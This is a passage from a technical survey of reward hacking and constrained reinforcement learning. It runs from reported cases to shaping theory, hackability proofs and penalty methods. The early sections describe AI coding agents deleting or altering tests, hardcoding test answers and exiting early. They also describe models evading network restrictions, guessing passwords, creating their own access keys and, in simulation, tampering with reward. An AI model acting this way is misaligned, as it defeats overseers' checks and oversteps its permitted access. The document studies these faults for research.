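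When a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, the tests are a proxy for a correct fix. Known exploits include deleting or changing the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, and exiting the program early with a success code. Some models search the project files for the original fix instead of working it out.

Both faults that Dharna and colleagues distinguish occur here. Writing code that works only on the test inputs exploits a flawed reward, since the tests cover too few cases. Deleting the tests or looking up the fix exploits a missing rule. A developer can forbid the deletion in one sentence or make the test files read-only. A rule against overly narrow code is much harder to check automatically.

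### What developers report from training

In the system card, a report released with Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that only satisfied the tests (quoted on a programming forum by Taucher, 2025). Anthropic attributed this at least partly to training that had rewarded such solutions.

Anthropic had another model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and flag anything surprising, and researchers read a selection. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip the work, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Instructions not to work around restrictions did not always help. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the fault behind them.

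Unlike collections of anecdotes, these figures have a denominator. They are still hard to interpret, because many episodes offer no opportunity for this kind of shortcut, and an automated reviewer can miss cases. The 0.05% also covers only one form of exploitation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a fault in training tasks that had the model operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A small share of these tasks opened on a login page, but the instructions contained no password. Models that guessed common passwords got further and earned more reward, and a few created new access keys for themselves.

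Anthropic noticed this fairly early in the run, when staff read transcripts. It then tested whether the habit had spread to tasks that had not shown the fault in training. Every model it tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess login details in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious workarounds in about 20% of attempts. Since all the models guessed, Anthropic can't tell from this test how much the faulty tasks in this run contributed. It removed the tasks from later training runs. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

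A model that obeyed a constraint against guessing passwords could not have finished these tasks honestly, so it would have earned no reward and learned nothing from them. This would have wasted computing time, but it would have been better than the model learning to break in.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew to be exploitable, to find out how frequent exploitation affects a model. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, this model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. The result is a warning about leaving faults in place, but it is not an estimate of how ordinary Claude models behave. Anthropic has also said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has increased its efforts to repair or remove faulty environments.

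Reward hacking also spread to new tasks in experiments on smaller models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in an environment built for studying reward hacking, and measured how often they exploited the tests in HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One model's rate rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards. Another's rose from 3% after the example solutions to 17% after reinforcement learning, so this increase came from the reward.

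*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether teaching a model rules beforehand prevents reward hacking. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow assigned rules or to hold certain values, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on exploitable programming tasks. The earlier training did not prevent reward hacking. However, the rules did not limit the reward the model could receive during reinforcement learning, whereas a constraint applies throughout training. The experiment is therefore evidence against teaching rules first and then rewarding violations, but it did not test constrained training.

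### Eight tasks with a loophole

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the widest comparison of models so far. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want, and counted how often it did so.

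In the programming settings, one of the tests requires a wrong answer, so only an incorrect or specially adapted program can pass them all. In the data-entry setting, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. A simple program checks only that each summary is present and correctly formatted, so a model that invents the missing one passes. In the sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording sales that don't count. A customer-service model can improve its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

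All the leading models in the study exploited their reward at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models, in which the second model was the first after further training with reinforcement learning. The further-trained model exploited more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, exploitation roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the increase may have been larger in programming because much of the training consisted of programming tasks.

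Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the leading models' training data, so they could not tell whether those models had learned particular exploits in training or a general way of reasoning that leads to them. Because they designed every setting to contain a loophole, the rates measure how often models exploit a loophole when there is one, not how often users will encounter the problem.

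The researchers also told the models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting, for example not to write code tailored to the tests. This lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming ones. An instruction in a prompt is weaker than a constraint because nothing enforces it during training. But the researchers knew exactly what to forbid because they had built the loopholes, an advantage most designers lack.

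## What theorems and controlled experiments show about faulty rewards

Recorded cases can't show when a faulty reward does harm. Researchers have studied this by proving what a reward function can guarantee, and by planting faults in simulated tasks and measuring the damage. The oldest of these results concerns reward shaping, which nearly all the designers in the observed sessions used.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

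Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

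Suppose an agent earns 1 point per metre of progress towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A circuit that takes it 10 metres closer also takes it 10 metres back and earns 10 points, so five circuits earn as much as reaching a goal worth 50. Riding directly to the goal also earns points for progress, but only once. Without discounting, an agent with enough time therefore earns more by circling, however much the goal is worth. If the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 20 metres contains about 40 metres of approach and earns about 40 points a lap.

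The obvious repair is to subtract a point for every metre of retreat, so that a full lap earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

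$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. The extra rewards from the first three steps, discounted in the usual way, add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After $T$ steps, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term disappears if the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or if it runs for so long that $\gamma^T$ is negligible. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal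 policies also stay near-optimal.

The individual rewards can still look wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle standing still 100 metres from the goal receives −99 + 100 = 1 point per step. Over an endless episode, these points have a discounted total of 100. A bicycle that rides to the goal by any route also collects a discounted total of 100 from the shaping, plus the reward for reaching the goal. The guarantee can fail if a time limit ends the episode while the bicycle is still far from the goal, because the final potential then doesn't cancel.

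Ng and colleagues also proved that any other shaping reward of this form changes the best policy in at least some environments, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to be sure the best policy stays the same.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* also explains why the method is safe. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. The paper proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with the potential added to its estimates. Shaping therefore acts as an initial guess that experience corrects.

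The ideal potential is the return the agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. A rough estimate is enough, since a poor one can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

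*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based version barely sped up learning, but it was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms, so a designer would have less need to tune their weights.

However, potential-based shaping preserves the objective that the designer wrote down, even if that objective is wrong. In OpenAI's boat race, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy under such shaping. Shaping would also have preserved the ranking in the seven driving papers whose reward functions scored a crash above staying parked. The lava penalty in Roy and colleagues' arena is meant to change which policy is best, so it is not shaping in this sense, and its weight still has to be set.

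### Proxies that can never mislead

The next question is how far a proxy reward can differ from the true one and still be safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and $J_2$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

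$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such switch exists in the set, the pair is *unhackable*. A pair can still be unhackable when the proxy gives equal scores to two policies whose true rewards differ.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, as long as the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

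A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. Suppose it gives 1 point for each room cleaned. It is unhackable if the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe examples fail once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so it scores lower on the proxy despite doing better on the true reward.

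Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return and so provides no guidance.

One version of the proof starts with an unhackable pair in which neither reward function is constant across policies. Some policy is then best by both measures, and some policy is worst by both. The agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode and follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Changing the coin's weight produces every return in between.

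Let X be any other policy. Suppose a coin with 50% heads matches X's proxy return, but it takes 70% heads to match X's true return. A coin with 60% heads then beats X on the proxy and loses to X on the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable after all. To avoid this, the two percentages would have to agree for every policy, and the two reward functions would then rank all policies identically.

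The coin toss only works for an agent that remembers the result. For agents without memory, the proof relies on the return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each policy can then be treated as a point in the space of these frequencies, and each reward function has a direction in that space in which the return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

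This argument applies to any set of policies that includes all the small variations around at least one policy. So it doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. Skalse and colleagues found useful unhackable pairs for every finite set of policies, such as the robot's fixed lists of rooms. But the neural networks in most current agents output probabilities, which can vary continuously.

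The theorem also implies that an ordinary constraint cannot rule out reward hacking, though it may make it less harmful. A rule such as "at most 1% of time steps in lava" removes some bad policies, but the set that remains normally still has volume. Within that set, a main reward that differs from what the designer wants is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the possible policies or limiting the optimisation, and they list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives worth exploring.

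### What the theorem leaves open

Hackability is a very weak property because its definition ignores how much true reward the agent loses and how likely the agent is to find the bad policy. In a simplified arena with finitely many states, a reward function with a lava weight of 0.050 would almost certainly be hackable with respect to one with a weight of 0.051, although nobody would notice the difference.

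Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and true rewards. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes the pair hackable, but an agent is unlikely to find it. For example, they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They call their definition "arguably too strict", write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest versions that would allow small losses or account for how probable each policy is.

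Later work has applied the definition to much smaller sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is unhackable over a set of two policies, a trusted reference and the policy that is best under the corrected reward. If the trained policy has a higher proxy score than the reference, it is therefore guaranteed to be no worse than the reference. The guarantee does not cover any other policy.

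A 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Skalse and colleagues discuss, is more worrying. It covers proxies that omit some of the things the designer cares about. If each of the things the designer cares about has diminishing returns, and getting more of one means giving up increasingly more of the others, maximising the proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Forgetting a term, such as passenger comfort, can therefore be much worse than getting its weight slightly wrong.

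*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as the agent gets better at the proxy. The paper uses the angle between two reward functions to measure how much they differ. A designer who doesn't know the true reward exactly, but can put an upper limit on its angle from the proxy, can calculate when to stop training before the true reward could have started to fall. Because the calculation assumes the worst case, stopping then can also miss true reward that further training would have gained.

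### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) chose a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and wrote nine deliberately faulty proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in only part of the environment. The researchers then trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues believed this was the first peer-reviewed study devoted to reward hacking.

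| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 policy | Health cost too small | No |
| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
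| Riverraid (a video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting penalised | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes, gradually |

The main comparison varied the size of the neural networks. Depending on the task, the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, agents with larger networks did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

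In one traffic task, for example, the agent controlled a few cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the others a little, while large networks avoided this slowdown by stopping their cars on the ramp.

A hypothetical example shows why stopping earns a higher reward than merging. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If another car merges, all 21 then drive at 27, so the average speed is 27. If it stops on the ramp instead, the others stay at 30 and the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, but the stopped car's passenger never arrives. A rule against waiting on the ramp for more than a minute would prevent this, but the designer would have to foresee the problem to write it.

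The researchers also varied capability in other ways:

- *Longer training.* In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell, although larger networks had done no harm.
- *Finer control.* In traffic, agents that could set their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward and less true reward.
- *Better information.* In the COVID-19 task, more testing of the population slightly lowered the true reward.

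The researchers measured the correlation between the faulty proxies and the true rewards over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the highest proxy score. It was positive in most of the tasks, including some where agents hacked the reward. The one exception was the traffic task with average speed, where the correlation was negative. Finding that good example episodes tend to get high returns therefore does not show that a reward function is safe.

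Pan and colleagues tested whether simple programs could detect harmful policies by measuring how differently they acted from a trusted policy from a small network. Each detector's score was how often it ranked a random harmful policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, though some reached almost 90% on others.

These networks were tiny by current standards, some with only a few units per layer. The sudden drops are still a useful warning, because tests of only the smaller networks would have given no reason to expect them. In Riverraid with a penalty for shooting, however, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the faulty proxy did no harm. Some agents in that game did find a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

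### Staying close to known behaviour

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally. It fails only when a car does something human drivers almost never do, such as stopping on the ramp. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) uses this observation to build a less strict definition of a good proxy.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre result that at least matches the base policy is therefore not hacking, and neither is a bad result from a proxy that lacked this correlation. The definition fitted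 all five tasks in which it was tested.

It also leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the trained policy's improvement over the base policy on the proxy, and $G$ its improvement on the true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often each state-action pair occurs. Each pair has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. $\chi^2$ is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. A pair that occurs 10% of the time under the new policy and 1% of the time under the base policy adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the average. The guarantee applies only if every pair that occurs under the new policy also occurs under the base policy.

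For example, suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true improvement is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the gain on the proxy no longer guarantees a true improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a training method called ORPO, which maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of $\chi^2$. A second neural network estimates the frequency ratios by learning to distinguish the behaviour of the two policies.

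Developers of language models use a related penalty when they train on human ratings, but theirs compares the probabilities of individual actions, usually with a measure called KL divergence. Over many steps, small differences in actions can add up to very different results. In the glucose task, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

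The experiments used a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, a language model trained on a learned reward, and three of the simulators from Pan and colleagues. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on time spent | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
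| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy, by a factor of 25 in traffic, but with the χ² penalty they all did better than it. In traffic and glucose, the penalised agents achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task they achieved only 11%, probably because good policies there differ a lot from the base policy, and the penalty discourages such differences.

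These results also use the best penalty strength for each task, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy usually can't do that. The method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, though, so the results don't depend entirely on this choice.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, kept the definition but changed the training objective. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them. This worst case can be written as a formula. In the same units as before, the agent's guaranteed improvement is

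$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Subtracting $g^2$ removes the part of the change in behaviour that the gain on the proxy already explains, so only the rest is penalised. With $r$ = 0.8, $g$ = 1 and $\chi^2$ = 1, the guarantee is 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 without the subtraction. With $\chi^2$ = 4 it is −0.24, almost the same as without the subtraction. The guarantee therefore improves most for agents that change their behaviour only as much as the proxy requires.

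The new agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO's in all the tasks, and did about as well on the researchers' chosen true reward. The worst-case result is expected, since the agents trained on exactly that measure. A broader test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the new method had the highest average and the least variation over most of the range of correlations.

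Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's second network received too little training to recognise unfamiliar behaviour reliably, so some agents still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training that network more reduced the problem. In such situations, the correlation does not limit how low the true reward can fall. The researchers excluded episodes with these visits from the worst-case returns and reported their frequency separately.

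A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. It identifies the weights under which the trained agent would score lowest, so a designer can see which parts of the reward function need attention. The variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the proxy.

Both versions need a value for $r$, the correlation with a reward nobody has written down. Liu and colleagues tried several values per task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$.

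### Faults made to order

The proofs and experiments show that a designer can't establish that a proxy is safe by reading it or by checking that it scores ordinary behaviour sensibly. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy can't be safe for every policy unless it ranks all policies correctly. The experiments show that the resulting losses can be large and depend on the agent's ability as well as the reward function. But four of the nine faulty proxies in the main experiment of Pan and colleagues did no measurable harm, so an imperfect reward is often good enough.

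Pan and colleagues wrote the faults themselves, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. They also decided what the true reward was. In their glucose task, the true reward is the patient's total cost and the proxy is the risk to the patient's health. The larger networks kept patients safer but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but made health the true reward and chose a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. In the COVID-19 task, many public health officials would want the "misaligned" agent, because it kept both infections and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions early.

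The true reward in the language-model task was only a larger learned reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on this model directly because they had found that agents could exploit it too. Real projects also have no hidden true reward for choosing a penalty strength.

Other proposed remedies depend on even more convenient conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever the agent's value estimates or its human raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents. The raters were simulated, and the method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. The boat's score for hitting targets was perfectly consistent, so raters applying it would not have disagreed.

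Singha's comparison included one constrained algorithm among nine rival methods, but Pan, Laidlaw, Liu and their colleagues tested no constrained algorithms. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless dismiss constrained reinforcement learning, citing Roy and colleagues, because they think it only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Their own method also shifts the difficulty, because the designer must supply a base policy and a penalty strength. Whether constraints are easier to specify depends on how a threshold differs from a weight.

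## Weights and constraints compared mathematically

Suppose a character can reach the green tile by two routes of equal length. Route A has an undiscounted return of 10, but 20% of its steps are in lava. Route B has an undiscounted return of 6 and avoids the lava. The designer wants the character to spend at most 1% of its time in lava, and can either subtract a weighted penalty for steps in lava from the return or impose the 1% limit as a constraint.

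With a penalty of weight $w$ on the share of steps in lava, A scores $10 - 0.2w$ and B scores 6. The scores are equal at $w = 20$. Below that weight the character always takes A, and above it always takes B. The lava rate is therefore 20% or 0%, and no weight singles out 1%.

If the character takes A in a share $q$ of its episodes, its average lava rate is $0.2q$, so the 1% limit allows $q$ to be at most 5%. The best policy under this limit takes A in 5% of episodes and B in 95%, with an average return of 0.5 + 5.7 = 6.2.

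If the designer later changes the main reward so that A returns 12, the two scores are equal at a weight of 30. A weight of 25, which used to keep the character on B, now makes it choose A every time. The 1% limit needs no change, and the best policy is still to choose A 5% of the time and B 95% of the time.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, likewise argue that in deep learning generally, a penalty weight sets the rate at which one goal is traded against another, while a threshold sets the level the designer wants. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight by repeatedly halving the search range took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

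They also argue that thresholds make it easier to hold developers to account. Lowering a weight relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, while raising a threshold from 1% to 3% is a visible decision. They apply this argument only to non-negotiable requirements. If the designer would accept a little more lava for a much faster trip, a weight may describe that preference better than a limit.

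### Could a cleverer reward do the same?

A penalty on the lava rate is only one possible reward function. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is right, then for any constraint there should be a reward function that can replace it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. One such task on a grid is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do.

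Their smallest example of this kind has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. If a reward function makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. Any combination of those actions is therefore also optimal, including choosing the same action in both states, which the designer wanted to exclude.

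Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists, provided the designer knows the whole environment and it has finitely many states. They then drew sets of acceptable policies at random in tiny environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward. Random sets are a poor guide to what designers ask for, though. The two-state example can be fixed by recording the agent's previous action in the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the next action differs.

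If only one deterministic policy is acceptable, there is always a reward function that makes it optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. However, the designer would have to know the right action in every state, which is usually what training is meant to find out.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and list five conditions:

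- *Completeness.* The designer can compare any two options, even if the verdict is indifference.
- *Transitivity.* Preferences do not go in circles.
- *Independence.* If X is better than Y, then a 5% chance of X is better than a 5% chance of Y when the other 95% is the same.
- *Continuity.* If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

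The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) proves that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if they meet five conditions: the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference, which constrains trade-offs over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies other goals that are difficult to express with Markov rewards, including modal goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to the start.

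Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an average can violate both independence and continuity. Under the 1% limit, the designer prefers taking route B for certain to taking route A for certain, because A breaks the limit. By independence, the designer should also prefer a 5% chance of B to a 5% chance of A when the character takes B the other 95% of the time. But the first option amounts to always taking B, which returns 6, while the second meets the limit and returns 6.2, so the designer prefers the second.

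Continuity fails because the 5% mix uses up the whole 1% allowance. The designer ranks this mix first, B second and A last, so continuity requires some gamble between the mix and A to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of A, however small, takes the gamble over 1%, and it then ranks below B.

A constraint can therefore express a goal that no Markov reward represents. It is less clear whether designers should want such goals, since in this example a trip through the lava is acceptable only because the character avoids the lava on other trips.

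### The constrained problem as a linear programme

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $C_k$, each with a threshold $d_k$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K$$

$J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is calculated like the expected return $J_R(\pi)$, as a discounted sum, but with the cost in place of the reward. If the cost is 1 on lava steps and 0 elsewhere, $J_{C_k}$ measures how often the character is in lava. A policy that meets all the limits is *feasible*, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest return.

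When there are finitely many states and the designer knows the transition probabilities, this is a *linear programme*, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the frequencies $x(s,a)$ with which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later steps for less. Returns and costs are both weighted sums of these frequencies, as in the geometric proof by Skalse and colleagues. The programme is

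$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_k(s,a)\le (1-\gamma)\,d_k \quad\text{for each } k\\
& \sum_{a} x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad\text{for each } s
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. The last line is bookkeeping: the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns discounted sums into averages. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the episode, for example, a limit of 1% corresponds to $d_k$ = 0.1.

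The solution gives the policy directly. In each state, the probability of an action is its frequency in that state divided by the state's total frequency. In the arena of Roy and colleagues, most of the state variables are continuous, so there are too many states to list, and the agent has to learn a policy from experience instead.

For the two routes, the programme reduces to maximising $6 + 4q$ subject to $0.2q \le 0.01$. The solution is $q = 0.05$, so the best policy chooses randomly between the routes. Without constraints, a finite decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that a constrained process may not, although $n$ constraints require random choices in at most $n$ states.

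According to the post, random choices are also hard to defend in products such as self-driving cars, where people will ask why the car did what it did. But the best deterministic policy, meaning one that makes no random choices, may earn much less reward than the best policy that does. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

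### How training finds the weight

Learning algorithms usually handle constraints by combining the return and the limits into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_{k}\lambda_k\left(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\right),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. The multipliers can be treated as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then makes $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks a limit, the opponent can push $\mathcal{L}$ down without bound by raising the multiplier for that limit. If the policy meets every limit, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which leaves the return $J_R$. The best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

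Now fix the multipliers first. The thresholds then add only a constant, and the agent has to maximise the expected sum of

$$R(s,a)-\sum_k \lambda_k\,C_k(s,a)$$

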